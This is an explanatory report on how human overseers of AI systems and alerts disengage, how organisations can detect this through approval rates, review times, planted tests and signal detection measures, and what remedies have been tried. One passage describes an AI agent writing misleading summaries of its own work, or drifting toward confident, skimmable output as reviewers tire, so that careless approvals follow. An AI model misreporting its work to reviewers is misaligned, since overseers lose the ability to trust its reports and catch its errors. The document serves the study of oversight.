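At Metro's control centre, the computer could acknowledge an alarm that no person had seen. A count of acknowledged alarms would then measure the software's behaviour rather than the controllers' attention.

Organisations may rely on such records when they decide how much risk to accept. Suppose an AI agent makes 100 serious errors a year, and the company assumes in its safety plan that human reviewers catch 90 of them. If the reviewers have started approving most actions unread and catch only 10, 90 errors get through instead of 10. The log would show a completed review for every action, so the company might see no need for another safeguard.

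The record can also be used against the person who clicked. Salber describes a friend, a senior doctor, who used a template to countersign a trainee's notes. He did not read the template carefully enough to notice a statement that he had examined the patient, who had gone into surgery before he could do so. When the case went badly, he was accused of lying in the medical record, although the problem had arisen during the operation.

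### Outcomes credited to the wrong decision maker

Organisations often evaluate an AI system by comparing its predictions with what happened later. If people's own decisions shape the data, the system can get credit for their judgement.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its estimate of each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Researchers examined its predictions for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, which random guessing would do half the time.

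| Predictions included | Patient with sepsis scored higher |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect a serious infection. The researchers think some of the model's data reflect this suspicion. If so, a hospital where every doctor ignored the score could still conclude the model was 87% accurate, because the score would rise after doctors suspected sepsis and ordered tests, and the diagnosis would then appear to confirm the prediction.

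The opposite mistake is to blame a good system for decisions people made without it. The people in the earlier example are right 80% of the time on their own. An AI with 90% accuracy could raise their results by 10 points if they always followed it. If they follow it in only 10% of cases, the gain will be about 1 point, and a before-and-after study would need about 25,000 cases in each period to detect it reliably. Managers could easily decide that the AI is useless, even though the gain was small mainly because people rarely followed it.

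The distortion can be worse if the organisation treats each final human decision as the right answer. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 900 are right:

| What the overseer does | Wrong final decisions | How accurate the AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects 80 of the AI's 100 errors and changes nothing else | 20 | 92% |
| Approves everything unread | 100 | 100% |
| Ignores the AI and decides alone, with 80% accuracy | 200 | 74% |

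The last row assumes that the person and the AI make errors independently, so they agree on 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The AI is equally accurate in every row but appears perfect when nobody checks it.

Retraining the AI on these decisions would pass errors on to its next version. If the overseer had approved the AI's advice without reading it, the training data would label all 100 of the AI's errors as correct, so retraining would not correct them. If the overseer had ignored the AI, the data would contain 200 human errors that the next version could learn.

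A similar problem could arise in Allegheny County. The county trained the original software on records from 2010 to 2014, before staff had any scores. In later records, the scores influenced some staff decisions but not others. Those decisions also affect the recorded outcomes, because the software predicts removal after an investigation. If staff wrongly declined to investigate a dangerous home, the record might show no removal, and a model trained on it could give similar homes low risk scores.

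### When independent judgement stops being a safeguard

The hotline staff would have done worse by following the scores more closely. Frequent disagreement is therefore often a sign that human oversight is working. However, it protects people without hiding a failure only if overseers respond to the quality of the advice.

In the first calculation, people followed 10% of the AI's advice regardless of whether it was right. Suppose instead that, in yes-or-no decisions, they accept 95% of its correct advice and reject half of its wrong advice. Joint accuracy is 90.5% when the AI is right 90% of the time, and 81.5% when its accuracy falls to 70%. These people are more accurate in both periods than those who mostly ignore the AI. Detecting the fall from their results also takes only about 230 cases in each period instead of 6,300.

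This kind of judgement requires evidence from outside the system. The hotline staff had the call and the family's records. Metro's controllers had no independent evidence, because their screens relied on the same track equipment as the train control system. Even a fully attentive controller would have seen the faulty section's false readings.

Correcting errors in the scores also requires skill. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the scores were introduced would correct errors as well as staff who had learned to decide without the scores. If new staff never practice deciding on their own, the county could gradually lose this safeguard while its rules still require a human decision.

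Even a skilled person who works independently of an AI does not always do better than the AI. For someone who is right 80% of the time, deciding alone is safer than following an AI that is right 70% of the time, but it adds 10 errors per 100 decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time.

Finally, if nobody else learns about a person's judgement, it protects only the cases that person handles. In the original example, managers would see joint accuracy of 79% after the AI had failed. If they took that as evidence that the AI worked well and let it decide alone, accuracy would drop to 70%.

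## Signs that an overseer has disengaged

An overseer's approval rate is easy to record, but two people with the same rate can differ greatly in how well they oversee. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 approval prompts from an AI agent, 30 of them for harmful actions. One reads carefully and rejects 27 of the harmful actions and 3 harmless ones. The other rejects 30 prompts at random. Both approve 97%, but the second reviewer stops only about one harmful action.

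*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer tries to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. The overseer's ability to tell bad outputs from good ones is measured by d′, which is about 4.0 for the careful reviewer and 0 for the random one.

Supervisors rarely know which outputs were bad, so they have to look for indirect signs in people's behaviour or create cases where they already know the right answer.

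A person who sees one case at a time cannot detect some bad outputs. If a system rejects slightly too many loan applicants from one district, each rejection may look reasonable, so a reviewer who misses the pattern has not necessarily stopped paying attention. Gaube and colleagues suggest that overseers look for this kind of unfairness in combined data from many decisions.

### What each signal detects and what imitates it

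Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list several ways to monitor people who oversee AI agents. They draw on earlier research but did not test the list themselves. The table combines three of their signals with two others that organisations can often get from records they already keep:

| Signal | What it may reveal | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
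| The override rate changes | The person has begun to approve or dismiss almost everything | The AI system has improved or worsened, or the cases have changed |
| Review time falls, or does not rise for harder tasks | The person decides without reading | The person has gained experience or read the material elsewhere |
| The person leaves supporting evidence unopened | They no longer look into doubtful cases | They already know the case, or the first screen is enough |
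| The person repeats one stock reason | They fill in the form without considering the case | The reason is true each time, or the menu offers little choice |
| The person agrees as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right | They approve outputs unread | The errors are too well hidden, or the person lacks the expertise to see them |

The override rate can change while attention stays the same. Suppose a developer improves the agent in the first example so that only 10 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. The careful reviewer, working as before, now rejects about 12 prompts instead of 30, and their approval rate rises to 98.8%. If the agent had not improved and the reviewer had begun rejecting 30 prompts at random, the rate would not have changed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether disagreement declines with fatigue or as the agent's work becomes more complex. A decline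 within one afternoon is more suspicious than a decline over a year, because the agent is unlikely to have improved in a few hours.

Review times can suggest that an overseer has disengaged if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if the agent's work gets more complex but reviews get no longer. Very short times are the most informative, because nobody can read a 400-word plan in three seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of engagement, because the reviewer may have left the prompt open while answering the phone.

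An overseer who doesn't open the evidence linked to an AI's advice may have disengaged, especially if they still ask for nothing more when the stakes rise. But an air traffic controller who watches the radar may have no reason to open the details of a conflict alert. Unopened evidence is most reliable as a sign of disengagement when the overseer needs it for the decision and can't get it anywhere else.

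Stock reasons, such as the "Clinician Reviewed" that the pharmacists entered for nearly nine in ten overridden alerts, are weak evidence by themselves. A supervisor can learn more by checking whether people did what they said they would do. If a doctor dismisses an alert because they "will repeat the measurement", the record should later contain a second measurement. This check works only for actions that would not have happened anyway.

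Agreement when the AI is right, compared with agreement when it is wrong, comes closest to measuring whether a person tells good outputs from bad:

agreement gap = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

The careful reviewer accepts 99.7% of harmless actions and 10% of harmful ones, a gap of about 90 percentage points, while the random reviewer accepts both at the same rate.

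A person who ignores the AI can still agree with it more often when it is right than when it is wrong, if they can decide the cases on their own. If they get 80% of yes-or-no decisions right and their errors are independent of the AI's, they will agree with it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong, a gap of 60 points. A large gap therefore makes it unlikely that the person is approving advice without reading it, but they may still be ignoring it. Comparing how often they agree with advice they saw and with advice the software hid from them can show whether they are ignoring it.

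An AI agent can also make an attentive reviewer look inattentive by describing its work misleadingly. The reviewer may read every word of the summary and still approve a bad action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing such summaries with the raw log of what the agent did. They also propose tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. This could happen if a company trains the agent on human approvals, because the training would reinforce whatever style led to careless approvals.

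### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) measured several of these signals at once. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, introduced a silent defect in two, and introduced a visible defect in two. Silent defects passed the automatic checks, while visible defects made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. The programmers were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

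In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges. A silent defect made its code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects that were not fixed (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

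| Average for silent-defect tasks | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, second round (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Participant's rating of their own thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62.2% | 42.5% |

Confidence was nearly useless as a signal. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed another rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. Finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough, so the rating might work less well as an early warning.

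Time on the task separated successes from failures more clearly, though successful participants presumably spent some of the extra minutes repairing the defect after finding it. Time is also a poor way to compare different tasks. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the task with the hardest silent defect, which one person in 12 fixed, and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where nine in 12 succeeded.

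During the pauses in typing, people may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, although the logs are not enough to confirm this. Keystroke rate and cursor movement did not distinguish successes from failures. Workplace software that treats a pause in typing as idleness could therefore penalise the people who check most carefully.

Smart glasses tracked participants' eyes. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect rested their gaze on fewer points per minute (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people with one success and one failure rested their gaze on more points per minute when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not reliably distinguish successes from failures either, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

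The researchers also traced where each attempt to check the code broke down:

| Stage reached | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Participant checked more than the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checks addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In five cases, the participant had the evidence in front of them but did not recognize what it meant.

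Most of these people had not disengaged. They tried to check the agent's work but chose the wrong checks or misread the results. Anyone judging only by the number of checks in a log would have classed 65 of the 71 attempts as active oversight and missed the improvement between rounds. After participants saw their first-round results, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while the share who made extra checks stayed at about 92%. Expertise also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

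Visible failures may have briefly restored people's attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came between them. The first result comes from 12 people and the second from six, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Overall, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. It is therefore plausible that attention fades quickly, but this needs a larger test. If it does, reviewers tested just after a well-known failure will seem more attentive than they usually are.

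### Doctors given unsafe sepsis advice

Eye tracking gave a more encouraging result in a hospital simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis. Each patient was a mannequin with a chart and a vital signs monitor, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctors examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. For two patients, the researchers had made the recommended doses dangerously high or low.

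The doctors said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. These figures give a d′ of about 1.5, so the doctors clearly distinguished unsafe advice from safe advice. They would have either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. Some of the 29% may have been reasonable disagreement, since nobody knows the ideal dose for each sepsis patient.

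Doctors also looked more at the unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report an average of 962 gaze fixations (moments when the eye holds still on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Doctors did not look noticeably more at the AI's explanations, and Festor and colleagues found no increase in attention to the patient's chart or monitor.

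A monitoring system that checked for unopened evidence would have flagged many of these doctors, even though most of them rejected the unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and evidently did not need to look again to see that the dose was wrong.

The hospital study compared eye movements for good and bad advice, while the programming study compared them for defects that people caught and defects they missed. A supervisor who wants to spot lapses needs the second kind of comparison, but doctors in the hospital study missed few of the unsafe doses because the doses were so extreme. In that study, the number of fixations also did not correlate with how far the advice moved a doctor's prescription. Doctors did not look longest at the explanations they later rated most useful, which is another reason to distrust self-reports.

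Only 19 of the 38 doctors had usable eye-tracking data, and senior doctors were under-represented among them. The doctors wore camera glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack. Nagendran and colleagues point out that filming staff and patients in a real hospital would raise privacy concerns. Gaze data can show that a group notices strange advice, but neither experiment supports using it to judge an individual's attention.

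### Planted errors and the rare-target effect

Airports were using planted errors long before Anthropic's trial. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, screeners get a message when they find or miss a projected item. They also get one when they raise an alarm and no item was projected, since the threat could be real.

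Airports use the results of threat image projection to judge individual screeners. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who catch too few projected items must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of projected items.

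Screeners who score well on these images may still miss real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of their targets. That figure comes from a different kind of test, so it is not directly comparable with the 88%, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about what the 88% measures.

We might expect a difference because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that, in the experiment that made this effect well known, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% of images did.

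*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. People became much more reluctant to report a target, with their response criterion, c, shifting by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items, d′, did not change reliably. There was no clear difference between professionals and novices. Small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, so the true average may be lower.

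Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and then becomes more reluctant to object (c rises from 0 to 0.7) while remaining just as able to tell them apart (d′ stays the same). They will now reject 72% of harmful actions and 2.4% of harmless ones. If 10 in 1,000 actions are harmful, about two more harmful actions will get through and about 75 fewer harmless ones will be rejected. Whether this change is a mistake depends on how much damage the two harmful actions would do. A reasonable response to rare dangers can therefore lower the catch rate, but it can't explain a d′ near zero.

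Planting errors to test an overseer makes errors more common, which can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. One in ten ordinary screens contained a target. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra screens, each with a target, into 250 ordinary ones, raising the overall share with a target from 10% to 25%. The students then found more of the targets in the ordinary screens.

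Most of the benefit was for targets that resembled the planted ones. In a later experiment, students searched for two different letters, one of which appeared in 80% of the planted screens. In ordinary screens, the share of those letters that students detected rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily have been chance. An organisation that plants only one kind of dangerous command may therefore train its reviewers to spot that kind, and may overestimate how well they spot the rest.

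The benefit is also limited in more realistic work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each image.

Feedback can make people more or less inclined to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards reporting nothing when people were told after every decision whether they were right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In the letter searches, students got feedback only on the planted screens, so every message reminded them that targets existed. A coding tool that congratulated its user after each safe approval might make the user more reluctant to refuse the next command.

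### How many tests a supervisor needs

A few planted errors say little about one person. If a reviewer's true catch rate is p, the chance that they miss all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest catch rate that is still consistent with a score of zero, a one-sided 95% bound:

highest plausible catch rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted errors, none caught | Highest plausible catch rate |
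|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

Zero catches in 20 is strong evidence of poor oversight, but the true catch rate could be as high as about 14%. Middling scores are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true rate from 27% to 73%.

Measuring a change takes more tests. To detect a fall from 80% to 40% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a supervisor needs about 20 tests before the fall and 20 after it. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 80 in each period. A reviewer who handles 100 prompts a day, one of them planted, would need four months of work to complete 80 tests, and their attention could change again in that time.

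Pooling results across a team is faster, but an average score of 50% could come from ten mediocre reviewers, or from five excellent ones and five who have stopped reading. The tests also need to be about equally difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a person's score could depend mostly on which tests they were given.

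Besides planting errors, the supervisor should include outputs known to be good and count how many the person rejects, which measures false alarms. Tests of alerts also need both true and false alerts, because a doctor who dismisses every alert would pass a test that used only false ones.

### Tests that people recognise

People may behave differently when they can tell that a case is a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their airport's system. After adjusting for how they had selected the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of images with a bag.

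Recognisable tests inflate the scores of the worst reviewers most. Suppose screeners always catch the 34% of tests that look unrealistic. A screener who scores 88% overall would then be catching about 82% of the realistic tests, while one who catches only 20% of the realistic tests would still score 47%. The ratings came from people who were studying the images for flaws, so screeners at work probably recognise fewer than 34%. Still, Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons. In 2022, they considered the system useful despite these problems, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the reliability and validity of such scores as poorly researched.

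Forensic laboratories have faced a similar problem. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test and that the test cases do not resemble ordinary work, which may inflate their accuracy. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a laboratory in Houston instead studied how real evidence arrived in each department, from toxicology to fingerprints, and made test cases that imitated it.

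An AI company could do the same by taking dangerous commands from past incidents and showing them in ordinary sessions at unpredictable times. The software would have to block any planted command from running if someone approved it. In a hospital, even a harmless test takes attention that a real patient may need, so tests on recorded cases may be safer, although staff will more easily recognise them as tests.

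### Staff privacy and gaming

Recording how long a person reads and what they open is workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff performance. The eye-tracking results add little to a log of decisions and times, so the most intrusive methods are hard to justify.

Employers could also use the scores to shift blame. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) writes that organisations should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can identify them. Both depend partly on the employer. For example, a reviewer who handles 200 prompts an hour may miss planted errors because the job is impossible.

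Once staff know that a signal affects their pay, they can produce it without doing the work it is supposed to indicate. The random reviewer in the first example would satisfy a supervisor who required a rejection rate of at least 3%. People can meet a minimum reading time by leaving the window open, and they can open every document without reading any. Mitchell and colleagues raise this concern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value when it becomes a target. Planted errors are harder to game if people cannot recognise them, but colleagues can warn each other about the current test.

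An employer can tell staff that some cases are tests without saying which ones. It could also agree in advance not to use individual results in decisions about pay or dismissal, and to delete detailed timing data after a few weeks. These limits reduce the harm to privacy and the incentive for staff to game the signals.

### A worked monitoring scheme

Consider an invented payments company whose AI system flags suspicious transfers. Each reviewer sees 1,000 alerts a month, of which about 50 are true, and either blocks the transfer or dismisses the alert. Since 95% of alerts are false, a good reviewer and a disengaged one could both dismiss 95%. The company could tell them apart in four steps:

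1. It groups alerts by type and difficulty, then compares each reviewer's dismissal rate, review time and use of evidence with their own earlier work on similar alerts.
2. If something has changed, an investigator judges a random sample of 100 alerts the reviewer dismissed, without seeing the reviewer's reasons.
3. Over the next month, the software mixes in 20 planted alerts that are clearly true and 20 that are clearly false. It intercepts the responses so that no customer's transfer is affected.
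4. A supervisor discusses the results with the reviewer and checks whether the screen showed enough information to judge the alerts.

The first step is only for choosing whom to test, because this kind of monitoring has its own base-rate problem. Suppose 5 of 100 reviewers have disengaged, and the signals flag 80% of them along with 5% of the attentive ones. That makes four disengaged reviewers and about five attentive ones, so a company that disciplined everyone flagged would punish more attentive reviewers than disengaged ones.

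The table shows how four reviewers might do:

| Reviewer | Alerts dismissed | Typical review | Dismissed alerts that were true | Planted true alerts blocked | Planted false alerts blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4 seconds, longer for large transfers | 0.8% | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Justified disregard |
| B | 95% | 2 seconds for everything | 5% | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Withdrawal by dismissing unread |
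| C | 95% | 45 seconds, evidence opened | 3.7% | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Effort without enough skill or information |
| D | 0% | 2 seconds for everything | None dismissed | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Withdrawal by accepting unread |

A and B have the same dismissal rate and both work fast, but only A's response depends on the alert. The planted tests alone indicate that A's true catch rate is above about 65% and B's is below about 22%. The investigator's sample would support the same conclusion, since on average it would contain about one true alert for A and five for B.

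C is the hardest to classify. C caught 6 of 20, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and C's long reviews do not fit with withdrawal. C resembles the programmers who ran plenty of checks but not the right ones, and pressing C to pay more attention would probably help little. D would look like the best reviewer if the company planted only true alerts.

Where people can decide without the AI, as doctors can, the company running the system would need to compare their decisions with and without its advice. If a doctor agrees with the AI in 76% of cases when the software shows the advice and 75% when it hides it, the advice is having almost no effect. If the doctor is right in 90% of those cases and the AI in 70%, not using the advice does little harm. If those accuracy figures are reversed, patients are losing the benefit of more accurate advice. Neither result shows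 whether the doctor reads the advice before deciding, so the supervisor would still have to ask.

A person can also be right to disregard alerts and still be inattentive. Suppose reviewer A dismisses every alert about payroll transfers within a second of opening it, and the investigator finds no true alerts in a sample of 100. The share that are true is then probably below 3%. At 3%, reading them would be worthwhile only if missing a theft were more than about 32 times as bad as a needless response, so ignoring them may be sensible. But a planted payroll alert with an obvious sign of theft would show whether A still glances at them. If A dismisses that one too, the company knows that nobody will notice when thieves start to target payroll.

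## What has been tried to restore attention

A company that finds a reviewer dismissing alerts unread has to work out why before choosing a remedy. Cutting the number of alerts will not help someone who stopped trusting the system after one bad mistake. Many experiments on remedies also measure only whether people use the AI more. Greater use improves decisions only if the AI does better than people would have done otherwise.

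### Distrust after visible errors

Participants in the 2015 studies of algorithm aversion had to accept all of a model's forecasts or none of them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), by the same researchers, relaxed this rule. People were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they performed better as a result.

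Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the idea with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. Everyone knew that the model missed by 80 bikes on average. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three rules:

| Rule | Chose the model | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
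| Accept every forecast unchanged, or work alone | 51.1% | 128 bikes |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes, or work alone | 73.9% | 110 bikes |
| See every forecast and adjust it freely | No choice offered | 100 bikes |

Much of the improvement probably came from more people using the model, because all three groups still did worse than the model's stated average. But some adjustments helped, since 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions.

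In another experiment, letting people adjust estimates made their predictions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people predict American students' results in a maths test. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's, which the researchers had selected to be almost identical. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when the estimate was final and 73% when they could adjust it, but the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles when adjustment was allowed.

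These people were still engaged, since they changed 63% of the estimates, but they chose poorly which ones to change. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of estimates and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the least accurate ones.

The two experiments are compatible because they compared adjustment with different alternatives. Without the option to adjust, many of the people predicting bike rentals would have guessed without the model, while those predicting test results would have submitted a good estimate unchanged. Letting people adjust forecasts can help when it brings them back to a good model, but it can do harm when they would have used it anyway.

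Bohlen and colleagues also showed about half of their participants charts of how each factor affected the model's forecasts. Among people who had to choose, 63.9% used the model with the charts and 60.2% without them. Across all participants, forecasts missed by an average of 109 bikes with the charts and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that they needed 1,289 people to reliably detect an effect this small. At Tapestry, allocators overruled the formula they could understand more often than the model they could not, so transparency may even reduce use.

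Another approach is to show people that an algorithm can improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to Overcome Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoided algorithms partly because they assumed that algorithms could not learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to choose it. This justifies more trust only if the algorithm does learn. A hospital's model may stay fixed for months, and doctors who believed it was improving would trust it more without getting better advice.

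Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tried changing which decision maker people regarded as normal. In one of their two studies, 594 people read about a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 students who later dropped out or failed. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was from 1 to 6:

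| Usual method in the scenario | Rating of the algorithm's errors | Rating of the officer's errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

The gap shrank mainly because people judged the officer more harshly. They were barely more forgiving of the algorithm.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion in *Interaction Context is Key*. The average effect was a modest 0.23 standard deviations, but changing the context in which people used the algorithm had a larger effect of 0.55. They recommend more research on telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, or describing the task as more objective. Neither message helps people recognise a bad recommendation, so both could increase automation bias as well as appropriate reliance. The meta-analysis measured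 aversion, so it does not show whether decisions improved.

### Too many alerts

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides better evidence, because it measured changes in patients' treatment. Researchers led by Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, limited drug-interaction alerts to combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to the new alerts in a random order. The trial included 9,887 patients, and after adjustment for other differences, the new alerts led to 12% fewer high-risk combinations being given (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that patients also had shorter stays, and better monitoring when doctors could not avoid a risky combination.

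Only five of the nine units had used drug-interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts rather than from removing useless ones. The main outcome also excluded any harm from combinations that the new list classed as lower risk.

At Gunma University Hospital in Japan, 55% of the 150 prescribers who answered a survey said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital removed two types of alert, which had interrupted prescribers about 13,000 times a month. One marked a drug as "powerful" but required no action. The other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription of seven or more drugs.

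After the change, the share of prescriptions with powerful drugs did not jump, and it then gradually declined. The share with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, so the unpopular alert for those prescriptions had probably influenced a few decisions. Takizawa and colleagues observed no harm to patients, but their analysis tracked prescriptions. They did not test whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

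Some of the evidence is only a projection. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* proposes making 14 refinements and switching off four alerts. It estimates from past records that these changes would eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts.

Hospitals can also sort alerts by severity or send them to different staff. At the Chinese hospital with three alert levels, mandatory alerts stopped far more prescriptions than reminders did, but the levels covered different problems, so the difference doesn't show that sorting made doctors more attentive. At the Mayo Clinic, sending the isolation alert to infection control administrators was recommended but not tested.

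*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* describes the best volume of alerts as unknown. Fewer interruptions also don't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer approval prompts did not refuse overreach more often.

### How often an agent should ask

Some agents have the opposite problem and let the user check only the finished result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people oversee such agents. Most followed the same routine. They checked the result, searched the steps for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected time for this routine:

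expected time = time to check + (chance of no error × time for the remaining steps) + (chance of an error × time to find it, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish)

The model averages the last part over every step at which the first error could occur.

Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds for each of 10 steps and gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the task correctly only 35% of the time. If it goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. A check after step 5 would reduce this to four steps, or 80 seconds. If the agent goes wrong at step 9, the check after step 5 would not reduce the number of steps it has to redo.

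Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, compared with a single check at the end. Time fell by about 29% when the error came early but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the schedule.

This experiment compared a few checks with one, so it cannot show whether a programmer who gets 100 prompts would benefit from getting 20. The model also assumes that people notice any error when they check, but in the researchers' first study, people who were deliberately checking failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

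Finally, the model accounts only for time, so it would give an irreversible deletion no more weight than any other step that takes equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Prompts that show the consequences

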